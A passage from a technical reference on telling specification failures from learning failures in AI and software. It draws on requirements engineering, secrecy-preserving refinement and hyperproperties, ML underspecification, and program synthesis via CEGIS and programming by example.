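Easterbrook uses the same parts to separate two kinds of checking. *Verification* means checking whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R given D. If all the statements are precise enough, these questions have objective answers that a computer could in principle find. *Validation* means checking whether the developers have found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. This always takes judgement, because people can disagree about what they want and what the world is like. R is fixed in the formula, so checking the formula cannot reveal that R leaves out something people want. Such an omission would be another specification failure in the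 terms used for AI systems.

### Where distribution shift belongs

Dividing failures into wrong objectives and wrong learned solutions leaves out false domain assumptions, which, by this reference's analysis, are often the best description of a distribution shift.

In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every training level. If we assume the coin is always there, the specification "get past the obstacles and go right" entails "get the coin". The agent met that specification well, but the researchers made the assumption false when they moved the coin.

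Most researchers call this a learning failure, which is also reasonable because the reward function covers coins in any position. The classification depends on what the designers meant the agent to rely on. If they meant it to handle any level with a reachable coin, that includes levels with a coin in the middle, so the agent fails to meet the specification. If they had said that coins would always be at the far right, the agent met the specification and the assumption failed. If the written objective was instead a high average reward on levels from a particular generator, the agent did well on the objective and the designers chose the wrong generator, which is a specification failure.

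Counting only the assumptions that somebody stated in advance makes it much harder to excuse a badly trained system. If we could add assumptions after a failure, we could always find a false one and excuse the system. When nobody stated any assumptions, as is usual in machine learning, we should leave the failure unclassified rather than conclude that the system is blameless.

False assumptions can also explain why a system works in one place and fails in another. Easterbrook describes a password system that works in an office, where people keep their passwords secret, but fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. The program and its specification are the same in both places. Jackson adds that installing a system can change the world in ways that are hard to predict, especially when it affects traffic or people's habits. The assumptions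 have to describe the world with the system running, which data collected beforehand may not show.

### When the specification contains data

We can write down S for the lift before building anything, but for many learned systems nobody knows how to do this. Daniel Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* considers a system that picks out images with stop signs. We can easily state the requirement that it return only images containing stop signs, as well as a human would, but nobody can write a usable rule that identifies all such images and no others.

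Berry proposes a specification made up of performance measures, the values that count as acceptable, and the information about the system's use needed to set those values. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain stop signs, and the system returns 400 images, 190 of which contain stop signs. It has found 95 percent of the images with stop signs (its recall), but only 47.5 percent of the images it returned are correct (its precision). This is good enough if people will look through the 400 images to prepare training data for another system, because it saves them from looking through all 1,000. In a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check, the same system would cause many unnecessary stops and could lead to rear-end collisions. Even when the use is fixed, whether the system meets its specification is not always a plain yes or no, because someone has to decide what to do if it narrowly misses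 one threshold and passes the others.

Berry also argues that the specification of a learned system includes the data it learned from. This changes what it means to say that a system meets its specification. For ordinary software, whether the code satisfies S is a question of logic, even though D and R are about the world. Once S contains data about the world, whether S is true becomes an empirical question. The domain assumptions must then include the claim that the data are true and representative, which no proof about the program can establish.

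Berry reports that Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, considers preparing training data so that a model behaves as desired to be requirements work, not implementation. Kästner classes checking with the customer that the data lead to the right behaviour as validation. On this view, the designers who trained a maze agent only on red doors left a gap in their requirements. Hubinger and colleagues invented that example to illustrate a different gap, between the objective and what the agent learned.

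Both descriptions make sense, but the maze case also has a reward for reaching a door, which is defined separately from the training mazes, so we can use it to say what those mazes left out. A system trained only on labelled photographs may have no such separate standard. If the photographs are the specification, then a missing kind of photograph is not an error by that specification, and a system that handles that kind badly has not violated it. Kästner's view is a good account of where people decide what the system should do. But a set of examples is still not a complete specification, because different models can fit the same examples and give different outputs on other inputs.

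*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description refers to the relevant part of the tax code, so one programmer can implement it and another can test it. The other returns the text spoken in an audio file. Everyone understands this task, but the description doesn't define when a transcript is good enough. Kästner argues that people use machine learning for exactly the functions they don't know how to specify. He also warns against exaggerating the contrast, because full formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts.

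Researchers are still looking for a better way to write requirements for such systems. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues describe specifying the data as an open challenge and propose using causal models to bring in expert knowledge. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a systematic process based on both what people need and the constraints of machine learning, and proposes a framework in response.

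### Why low average loss is not enough

A low average loss cannot replace refinement, because refinement is a condition on every input, and a system can have a low average loss but still violate the specification on some inputs.

A square-root program might be right for every whole number from 0 to 99 except 10, for which it returns 0. If all 100 inputs are equally likely, its error rate is 1 percent. But it does not refine the specification, because the specification requires a correct answer for 10. The error rate depends on how often each input occurs, so it would be 50 percent if half the inputs were 10, even with the same program and specification.

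Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues describe the same difference in practice in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*. In traditional software, violating the specification on a single input is a bug. Developers expect a learned model to make some mistakes, so they measure how often it fails. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring this separately for each important kind of case, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs or in bad weather, and treating the results as a "soft" specification. This is much more informative than one overall average, which may look excellent for a pedestrian detector tested only on sunny days. But the measure for each kind of case is still an average.

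The guarantee about replacing parts also fails when the requirement is only an average. Suppose a car's detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians in any one video frame, at random, and the braking system compensates by combining several frames. A new detector misses only 1 percent, but they are all people in wheelchairs, and it misses them in every frame. The car is now more dangerous, even though the new detector has a lower error rate. If the new detector had refined the old one, this could not have happened in a system where refining a part refines the whole.

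Back defines refinement relative to a chosen standard of correctness, which could be "average loss below some threshold". One program would then refine another if its average loss were equal or lower, and the relation would still be transitive. But a refinement could introduce new wrong answers, it would hold only for one distribution of inputs, and it would no longer be safe to replace parts separately. The same is true of reinforcement learning when the objective is a high expected sum of rewards. However, an average loss of exactly zero guarantees that every answer is correct, provided that only correct answers have zero loss and every permitted input has some weight in the average. Zero loss on a finite set of training examples establishes this only for those examples.

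### Four conditions for a clean split

From these comparisons we can derive a test for whether a failure divides cleanly into specification failure and learning failure. The test is this reference's own synthesis. It has four conditions:

1. Someone has stated the objective independently of the training examples.
2. The objective gives a verdict on cases outside the training examples.
3. Someone can check the learned solution against the objective.
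4. Someone has stated the domain assumptions separately.

The first condition is that some version of the objective exists independently of the examples. If the examples are the only specification, we have nothing to compare them with, and cannot say whether they were a poor statement of the objective or a poor way of teaching it. This condition is usually a matter of degree. Easterbrook warns that even in ordinary engineering, people never fully separate the problem from its solution, because building a system changes their understanding of what they want. The objective can change in this way and still meet the condition.

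The second condition is needed because a learning failure usually appears on a new case. The square-root postcondition applies to every whole number, including those no one has tried. But the programmers' approvals in the pull-request scenarios covered only the code they had reviewed, so researchers had to imagine what the programmers would have approved later.

The third condition is separate because an objective can cover every case and still be impossible to check a program against. We can prove that a square-root program is correct, or at least square its answer and compare the result with the input. Developers usually can't prove that a neural network is correct, so they have to run it on particular cases. These tests can show that the network departs from the objective, but not that it never will. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, as with a complicated plan whose effects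 take years to appear, there may be a learning failure that nobody can identify.

Without the fourth condition, we would have to blame every false assumption on either the objective or the learner. CoinRun meets the condition only in hindsight. The researchers created the shift themselves, so they knew that the coin's position had changed. If the agent had failed in ordinary use, someone would have had to find out which of the many regularities in its training levels no longer held, and then decide whether the agent had been entitled to rely on it.

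## How can a program meet its specification and still be wrong?

Refinement guarantees that a program does nothing its specification rules out. This is enough for the square root, but not for every requirement. The standard counterexamples are requirements about keeping information secret.

Suppose a specification lets a program output either 0 or 1, and the same machine holds a secret bit h. A program that outputs h meets the specification, because h is always 0 or 1, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret. The program is also a valid refinement under weakest preconditions. The specification guarantees a postcondition Q only if Q holds for both outputs, while the program needs Q to hold only for the output h, so the first condition implies the second for every Q. Computer scientists call this kind of leak through a valid refinement the *refinement paradox*.

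*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how a program that meets its specification can leak a whole key. The specification has a single operation, which returns true or false. The program copies a private key, stored as a whole number, into an internal variable. At each call it returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number, rounding down. If the key is 13, the variable goes from 13 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the first four calls return false, true, false, false. Writing 1 for false and 0 for true, and reading the results backwards, gives 1101, which is 13 in binary.

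In another of their examples, a login system has an operation that must list all the accounts but can do so in any order. The program sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password is lower than a guess, and in descending order otherwise. Every list is complete and correct, but its order reveals whether the password is lower than the guess. An attacker who controls the guess can halve the remaining possibilities with each call and find one password among a million in about 20 calls.

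Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who wants a program that contains the leak and can still be proved correct. But an automatic search that checks only the specification could also produce such a program, because the specification doesn't rule out the leak.

### Why a condition on single runs cannot express secrecy

A *trace* is a record of one run of a program. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces are in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because we can check each run by itself. Refinement settles choices that the specification left open, which removes traces. The remaining traces were already acceptable, so a program that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it after refinement.

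Secrecy behaves differently, as an example in *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) shows. A program has a secret bit, hi, and a public bit, lo. A trace gives their initial and final values, with hi written first, so (10,11) means that hi stayed at 1 while lo went from 0 to 1. From each of the four possible starts, hi keeps its value and lo can end as either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible traces. This satisfies *possibilistic noninterference*, which requires that the set of possible final values of lo does not depend on the initial value of hi. Removing (00,01), (01,01), (10,10) and (11,10) leaves four traces, in which lo always ends equal to hi.

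| Start (hi, lo) | Possible ends before | Possible ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 or 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 00 or 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 10 or 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 or 11 | 11 |

The program now copies hi to lo. All four remaining traces were possible before, but anyone who sees the final value of lo now knows the secret.

So no trace property can express this kind of secrecy. Such a property would have to allow all eight traces of the original program, because that program keeps the secret. The smaller program's four traces are among those eight, so it would also satisfy the property, even though it leaks the secret.

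*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines requirements on a program's whole set of traces. A *hyperproperty* is the set of trace sets that a program is allowed to have. If T is the set of the program's traces, a trace property P requires T ⊆ P, while a hyperproperty H requires T ∈ H. Naumann and Ngo compare the difference to judging a book. A book is spelled correctly if every sentence is, but we can't tell whether it is suspenseful by checking its sentences one at a time.

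A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable only if enough other runs are fast. A limit on average loss has the same form.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is still safe for exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. One example is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same. Removing runs only leaves fewer pairs to compare. *Generalized noninterference* is not subset-closed. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and a refinement can remove that third run. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that, conversely, adding the missing runs can make a set that violates the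 condition satisfy it, so a program with more possible behaviors may be safer.

### How to make refinement preserve secrets

The simplest fix is to write a specification that leaves the program no choice, for instance by requiring the list of accounts in ascending order. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical. No general procedure can decide whether a specification is complete in this sense, and a complete specification can become incomplete when a developer changes how the data are represented. Another blunt fix is to forbid the removal of any traces. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) notes that a compiler could then not replace a scheduler that may run tasks in any order with one that uses a fixed order.

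*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) changes the refinement relation instead. It gives each program state a *shadow*, the set of values the secret could still have as far as an observer who knows the program's text can tell. A refinement must meet the usual conditions and must not remove any value from the shadow.

Suppose the secret h is 1, and the observer knows only that it is 0 or 1. After "set v to any bit", where v is visible, the shadow (the set of values the observer thinks h could have) is still {0, 1}. After "set v to h", the observer can read the secret from v, so the shadow is {1}. Because the shadow has lost the value 0, "set v to h" is no longer a valid refinement of "set v to any bit". "Set v to 0" is still valid, because it reveals nothing about h.

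In exchange, developers have to assume a stronger observer. A program that copies h into v and then sets v to 0 must count as leaking h, even though the final value of v reveals nothing about it. Suppose the next instruction is "set v to any bit". Setting v to 0 just before this makes no difference, so a developer could delete that step and then implement "any bit" by leaving v as it is, which would reveal h. To keep these ordinary simplifications, Morgan has to assume that the observer remembers every earlier value of v. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) adapts the shadow to models of infrastructures with human actors and access policies, and proves that refinement preserves security there under a compatibility condition.

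Programs that run at the same time make the problem harder, because one can see what another is doing halfway through an operation. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation that sends a message to another thread (a task running alongside others). An insecure version tells the sender when the recipient's queue is full, which the recipient can influence to pass information back even if the security policy forbids it. It also increases a counter before checking whether the message is permitted, and decreases it again if not. The final count is right, but another thread could notice the brief change and learn that someone tried to send a message. If developers compare only the contents of the queues, both the secure and insecure versions refine the same specification.

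Sun and colleagues instead match the steps of the implementation to steps of the specification. An implementation step may change what a thread can observe only if the matching specification step does too, and the policy has to permit both or forbid both. They applied this method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs separated on shared hardware. They found that two hidden channels known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore version, and they proved a corrected design secure with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

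Their model leaves out timing. This is a gap because one of Jaeger and Hardin's programs returns the right list but first waits for a time that depends on the password.

### Is the choice free, or does the program have to vary?

The specification "output 0 or 1" can mean different things. The designers may not care which bit the program outputs, so a developer can choose one and always use it. This is *underspecification*. Or they may want both outputs to remain possible whenever the program runs, as in a lottery, which is a requirement of *nondeterminism*. *Structured Specifications and Implementation of Nondeterministic Data Types* uses an example of refinement to motivate this distinction. Many formal languages use the same notation for both. Morgan notes that a single choice operator usually stands both for the implementer's freedom and for ignorance about what will influence the program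 while it runs.

Secrecy is a separate requirement again. A program that always outputs 0 never varies, but it doesn't leak anything either.

| What the designers meant | Always output 0 | Toss a coin | Output the secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either bit will do | right | right | right |
| The bit must not depend on the secret | right | right | wrong |
| Both bits must be possible, whatever the secret is | wrong | right | wrong |

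Ordinary refinement accepts all three programs in every row, so we cannot tell from a successful proof whether the designers got what they wanted. If they needed a lottery but specified a free choice, a program that always outputs 0 meets the specification, and the fault lies in what the designers wrote. We would make the opposite mistake if we blamed a program for always sorting its list of accounts when the designers didn't care about the order.

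Jaeger and Hardin suggest that "paradox" may be too strong a word. Refinement constrains what a program outputs, while confidentiality constrains how it produces that output. Similarly, the stricter standard for feedback on the pull requests rewards right actions only when they are done for the right reasons.

### Fifty models with the same test score

Machine learning has a statistical version of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the training domain set aside for testing). These models may still behave differently outside that domain.

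In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so developers could not have used the ordinary test to identify the models that handled pixelation better.

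The seed explains the spread between models, but not the 56-point drop in their average. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which doing well in training itself favours the unwanted behaviour. A better seed would not fix a structural failure.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models that learn different rules from training data that fit both. The data are sequences of brackets. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test uses sequences such as ")(", which only the counting rule accepts. Models that learned nesting reject these sequences and score 100 percent, while models that learned counting accept them and score 0.

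Larger language models may differ less from one random seed to another. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differed in their predictions of the next word or word fragment. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did, and agreement was less reliable on rare words. This is encouraging, although models that agree on ordinary text could still differ after a distribution shift.

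Variation between seeds also affects how researchers compare models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test used in medical imaging, so researchers need more evidence to claim that one model is better than another.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that language models often answer underspecified tasks consistently. The researchers gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and took ten programs from each model for each task. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs were indistinguishable in behaviour for between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model. In these cases the programs all followed one reading of the task, so comparing them would not reveal that other readings were possible. This again shows that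 underspecification differs from nondeterminism, since a description can leave a choice open even when the system never varies its answer.

### Specification, learning or language?

If the written specification is only "output 0 or 1", the leak in the program that outputs the secret is a specification failure, because the designers wanted secrecy but did not write it down. If they had specified noninterference and the program still leaked the secret, the error would be in the program, and it would be a learning failure if training had produced that program.

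Sometimes, though, the designers know exactly what they want, but their language can only express conditions on single runs. By the definitions used here, this is still a specification failure, because the written objective departs from the intended behaviour. More careful writing would not fix it, because the designers need a more expressive language or a stricter refinement relation. HyperLTL, a logic that can compare several runs, can express generalized noninterference, but Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that it cannot express many other hyperproperties.

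Ordinary reward functions have a similar limit. Suppose an agent sees h and outputs a bit, and its reward r(h, output) depends only on that run. If h is 0 with probability p, the expected rewards of four simple policies are:

- Copy h: p·r(0,0) + (1 − p)·r(1,1)
- Output the opposite of h: p·r(0,1) + (1 − p)·r(1,0)
- Always output 0: p·r(0,0) + (1 − p)·r(1,0)
- Always output 1: p·r(0,1) + (1 − p)·r(1,1)

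Copying h and outputting its opposite both leak the secret. Their expected rewards add to the same total as those of the two constant policies, so no r can rank both leaking policies below both safe ones. The designers could reward only the output 0, but this removes the free choice, as requiring a sorted list does. A score for the whole policy, like davidad's J, doesn't have this limit, because it can compare what the policy does for different values of h.

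The limit of language isn't the problem for the image classifiers, because we can judge each answer by itself. If the written objective was high average accuracy on images like those in the ordinary test, every model that reached the required accuracy met it, and the designers failed to specify what should happen with pixelated images. If the objective was to label every recognisable image correctly, the models didn't meet it, and the failure is one of learning. Training and testing on ordinary photographs would look the same in either case, so we can classify the failure only if the designers stated which objective they meant.

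## Does the split hold when programs are synthesised from specifications or examples?

In program synthesis, a user describes what a program should do and a tool called a synthesiser searches for a program that does it. Some synthesisers work from a logical specification, like the one for the square root, and others from only a few examples of inputs and their correct outputs. The split between specification failure and learning failure is very clear when there is a logical specification and an exact check, but it mostly disappears when there are only examples.

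Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe both kinds of synthesis in one framework. The synthesiser chooses from a *candidate class*, a set of programs usually fixed by a grammar of allowed operations. The specification is the set of acceptable programs in this class. (Jha and Seshia use a set of programs instead of a set of runs because some security policies, as we saw with secrecy, are not conditions on single runs.) The *learner*, the part that searches, cannot access the specification directly. It can only query an *oracle*, for instance about whether a candidate program is correct. The oracle may be a theorem prover, a testing tool or a person.

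### Propose, check, repeat

The best-known method of this kind is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS:

1. The learner finds a program that is correct on all the examples collected so far. At the start there may be none, so any program will do.
2. The oracle, here called a verifier, checks the program against the specification on all possible inputs.
3. If the program passes, the synthesiser returns it. Otherwise the verifier supplies a counterexample, which is an input on which the program fails.
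4. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and returns to step 1.

Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, work through a small case. The synthesiser has to find a function f that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification is that f(x, y) ≥ x, that f(x, y) ≥ y, and that f(x, y) is equal to x or y. The grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition and "if … then … else". The search might go like this:

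| Round | Candidate | Fails on (x, y) | Returns | Should return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y, else x | nothing | – | – |

The candidate in round 4 gives the right answer on all three earlier counterexamples, because at least one of the numbers is 0 each time. It fails when both numbers are 1, since 1 + 1 is 2.

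A *sound* verifier accepts only programs that meet the specification on every input, so an accepted program cannot be a learning failure. If the verifier is also *complete*, it accepts every program that meets the specification, so the synthesiser never rejects a correct one. This holds however the learner picks its candidates, even if it guesses at random. Its inductive bias affects only how long the search takes and which of the acceptable programs it finds.

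Many verifiers are weaker than this. Jha and Seshia's version of CEGIS requires the counterexamples to be real, but doesn't require the verifier to be able to prove a program correct. One of the verifiers they study looks only for counterexamples below a fixed size. Suppose a program should accept exactly the whole numbers above 150, and the verifier tries only inputs below 100. A program that accepts everything above 120 is wrong on the 30 numbers from 121 to 150, but the verifier never tries them. If the synthesiser returns this program, that is a learning failure in the ordinary sense.

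### What an exact check leaves open

Even with a sound and complete verifier, the specification can be wrong. Alur and colleagues also consider a specification that only requires f(x, y) to be greater than both x and y. The larger number plus one satisfies it. A user who wrote this specification but wanted the maximum would receive the wrong program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.

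The candidate class may also contain no solution. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, take the correct specification of the maximum but remove "if … then … else" from the grammar. Every remaining expression is equivalent to ax + by + c for some whole numbers a, b and c. Four inputs are enough to show that none of them works:

- The maximum of 0 and 0 is 0, so c = 0.
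- The maximum of 1 and 0 is 1, so a = 1.
- The maximum of 0 and 1 is 1, so b = 1.
- The maximum of 1 and 1 is 1, but the expression is now x + y, which gives 2.

If a synthesiser's designers choose a language too small to express any program that meets the specification, the failure is hard to call either a wrong objective or a wrong learned solution. The specification is what the user wanted, and there is no learned solution to depart from it. A neural network that is too small for its task has a similar problem, but training still produces a network, which someone may then deploy, whereas a synthesiser with an exact check produces no program.

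Finally, the search may never end. The synthesiser must eventually finish if the candidate class is finite and every counterexample rules out at least one candidate, but with an infinite class it may keep trying larger and larger programs. Someone watching it run often can't tell whether a solution exists, because no algorithm can decide this in general. Hu and colleagues also show that for some problems with no solution, you can still find a program that fits any given finite set of examples, so no number of counterexamples will show that the search is hopeless. Their tool proved that there was no solution for 59 of 132 test problems, all of which existing synthesisers had failed to settle.

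A search can also fail to end because of the counterexamples the learner is given. Jha and Seshia prove that some classes of programs are learnable with arbitrary counterexamples but not with counterexamples below a fixed size. Since the designers of a synthesiser normally also choose the verifier that supplies the counterexamples, a better verifier may be the right repair.

### Overfitting that costs only time

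Learners in this loop often pick up wrong rules, as when the candidate x + y fitted three examples but was wrong. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, define the *potential for overfitting* as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit all the current examples but do not meet the specification. If this number is zero, the learner cannot choose wrongly. Adding operations to the grammar never lowers the number, because the old wrong expressions are still available.

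Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, each of which includes everything in the one before. The problems ask for a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true every time a program starts another pass through a loop and that is strong enough to prove the program's final result. In one problem, called fib_19, x counts up from 0 to n, while y starts at m and begins to rise only once x has passed m. The invariant has to prove that y ends up equal to n. One of the tools, LoopInvGen, gave these results:

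| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | tests of whether two numbers are equal | failed | – |
| Intervals | greater than, less than | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

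The smallest grammar was too small, and every grammar larger than Intervals made the problem harder. The tool found the same invariant with Polyhedra and with Peano, so the extra operations did not change the answer. But they let the tool generate complicated intermediate conditions, with terms such as x²y > 1, that were unlikely to hold beyond the examples.

Overfitting explains only some of the slowdown. When Padhi and colleagues compared successful runs of LoopInvGen on the same problem, the richer grammar was slower in 65 percent of cases. The number of rounds stayed the same in about two thirds of these slower cases, which suggests that the tool took longer because it had more expressions to search through. The number of rounds rose in 27 percent of the slower cases.

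Some overfitting is unavoidable. Padhi and colleagues prove that if a grammar is rich enough, then for any learner and any limit on the number of counterexamples, there is a solvable problem that the learner can't solve within that limit. A different learner could solve it, for instance by happening to try the right answer first.

Their remedy is to run several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and take the first solution. This is safe because the full grammar can express anything a smaller one can, and the verifier still checks the solution against the same specification. Running many copies takes a lot of computation, so they also built a version that moves between the grammars in a single search. On problems from a 2018 competition, this version solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

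Wrong candidates only slow the tool down, because the verifier rejects them. At worst, the tool gives up without an answer. In CoinRun, by contrast, the original training could not produce a level with the coin in the middle, so it never ruled out "go right".

### When the examples are all there is

In *programming by example*, the user gives a few inputs with their correct outputs and no other specification. The best-known system is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. If a user changes "Nancy FreeHafer" to "FreeHafer, N." in one row, FlashFill can infer a rule and apply it to the rest of the column.

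Suppose a user gives a synthesiser two examples: (3, 5) should give 5, and (2, 7) should give 7. "Return the larger number" and "return the second number" both fit. The user wants the larger number, but the synthesiser produces a program that returns the second number. Did the error come from the examples or from the synthesiser?

If the examples are the written objective, the program meets it. Padhi and colleagues say their notion of overfitting does not apply here, because any program that fits the examples is a valid solution. By the definitions used so far, this would be a specification failure. But so would a program that returned 5 for (3, 5), 7 for (2, 7) and 0 for everything else. No program that got the examples right would count as a learning failure, however badly it generalised.

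This is unsatisfying because a synthesiser doesn't choose at random among the programs that fit. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) describes such a system as a language and a *ranking function*, which orders the programs. The system returns the highest-ranked program that fits the examples. If the ranking favours short programs, the system picks "return the second number", since the whole program is just y.

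One can still blame the examples. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) judges examples by how well they single out one intended result, and warns that with too few of them even a sensible ranking may pick the wrong program. Neither of our examples had the larger number first, and one that did would have shown which program was intended. But choosing examples this well is hard for users. In the exercises studied in *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), hundreds or thousands of programs no longer than the intended one typically matched the initial examples.

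There is also a good case for blaming the ranking. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* explains that designers tune rankings to pick, from very few examples, the program most likely to do what the user expects on new data. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, used machine learning to improve the ranking in FlashFill. On more than 175 tasks, many of them from Excel help forums, they reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. So whether the same two examples are enough may depend on the ranking.

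In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) study a synthesiser that ranks programs by the probability a language model gives them. It requests the correct outputs for further inputs and eliminates programs that get them wrong, until one program has more than half of the remaining probability. It treats programs as the same if they agree on a fixed sample of inputs. Chan and Cotterell prove that the synthesiser returns a wrong program if and only if some wrong program started with a higher probability than the intended one and fits every answer the synthesiser received.

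Suppose that after our two examples, "return the second number" has a probability of 60 percent, "return the larger number" has 30 percent, and other programs share the rest. The synthesiser immediately returns "the second number". It would have returned the right program, "the larger number", if the two probabilities had been swapped. It would also have done so if the user had supplied one more example that ruled out "the second number", because "the larger number" would then have had at least 75 percent of the remaining probability.

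The error therefore occurs only when the ranking is misleading and the examples are uninformative, so correcting either one prevents it. Ngo's test, which is based on how much the training feedback would have to change, doesn't separate the two causes. Adding one example is a very small change, which suggests a specification failure, but a small change to the ranking would have worked just as well. We can sometimes tell which repair is more promising. In Chan and Cotterell's experiments, the language model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited accuracy, which is a reason to work on the ranking there.

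Another approach is to infer more from the user's choice of examples. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) describes a synthesiser that assumes the user picked examples to be informative, and favours the program that such a user would have illustrated with the given examples. This doesn't help with our two examples, since a user with either program in mind would have done better to include a pair with the larger number first. It also adds a domain assumption about how people choose examples, which is false if a user just takes the first two rows of a spreadsheet. The synthesiser may then choose the wrong program even though the examples are accurate.

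### Adding the missing example

Suppose the user notices that the program returns 4 for (9, 4), and adds an example with the correct output, 9. A synthesiser that tries the shortest expressions first can no longer use y. It can't use x either, because x returns 3 for (3, 5), and no sum of x, y and constants built from 0 and 1 fits all three examples. The shortest expression that fits them is "if x ≤ y then y, else x". It returns 5, 7 and 9, and is the program the user wanted.

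This is the counterexample loop again, with a person in place of the verifier. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes it as the usual way to work, with the system returning the first program it finds and the user refining the examples if the result is wrong. But a person checks only the outputs they happen to look at. The program "if x is less than 5 then return y, else return x" also fits all three examples, but wrongly returns 6 for (6, 8). The synthesiser avoided that program only because it is longer, so even after the correction, the right answer depends partly on the ranking.

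A synthesiser can also look for the missing example. Jha and Seshia describe a query that takes a program and the examples it fits, and looks for a different program that also fits them, along with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For instance, "the second number" and "the larger number" give different outputs on (9, 4). The user then only has to supply the correct output for that input. If no other program in the class fits the examples, the synthesiser doesn't need another one from the user.

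Chan and Cotterell choose the input whose answer should be most informative. On the CodeARC benchmark, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, while using up to 10.5 fewer examples. *Programming by Examples (and its Applications in Data Wrangling)* also describes systems that ask the user for clarification as well as ranking programs. When asking takes this little effort, the most useful criticism of our synthesiser may be that it returned a program without first asking for clarification.

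*CodeARC* (2025) replaces the user with a hidden program. A language model can run the hidden program on inputs of its choice, propose its own version, and have a testing tool look for inputs on which the two differ. In one run, the model had to reproduce a check for whether all the items in a collection are different. Its first attempt compared the items in pairs and passed the given examples, but the testing tool found an input on which the hidden program stopped with an error and the model's version did not. The model switched to a method that produced the same error, and the tool accepted the new version. The first attempt was a learning failure by the written objective, though a user who only wanted to find duplicates might have preferred it.

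### Which of the four conditions hold?

These settings differ mainly in what the objective covers and how well anyone can check a program against it.

| Setting | Objective independent of the examples? | Verdict on new cases? | Can someone check the program? | Domain assumptions separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical specification, exact verifier | yes | yes | yes | only if the user states them |
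| Logical specification, limited verifier | yes | yes | can find faults but not rule them out | only if the user states them |
| Hidden program, testing tool | yes | yes | can find faults but not rule them out | no |
| Examples and a user who answers queries | partly, in the user's head | when the user is asked | one case at a time | no |
| Examples only | no | no | only on the examples | no |

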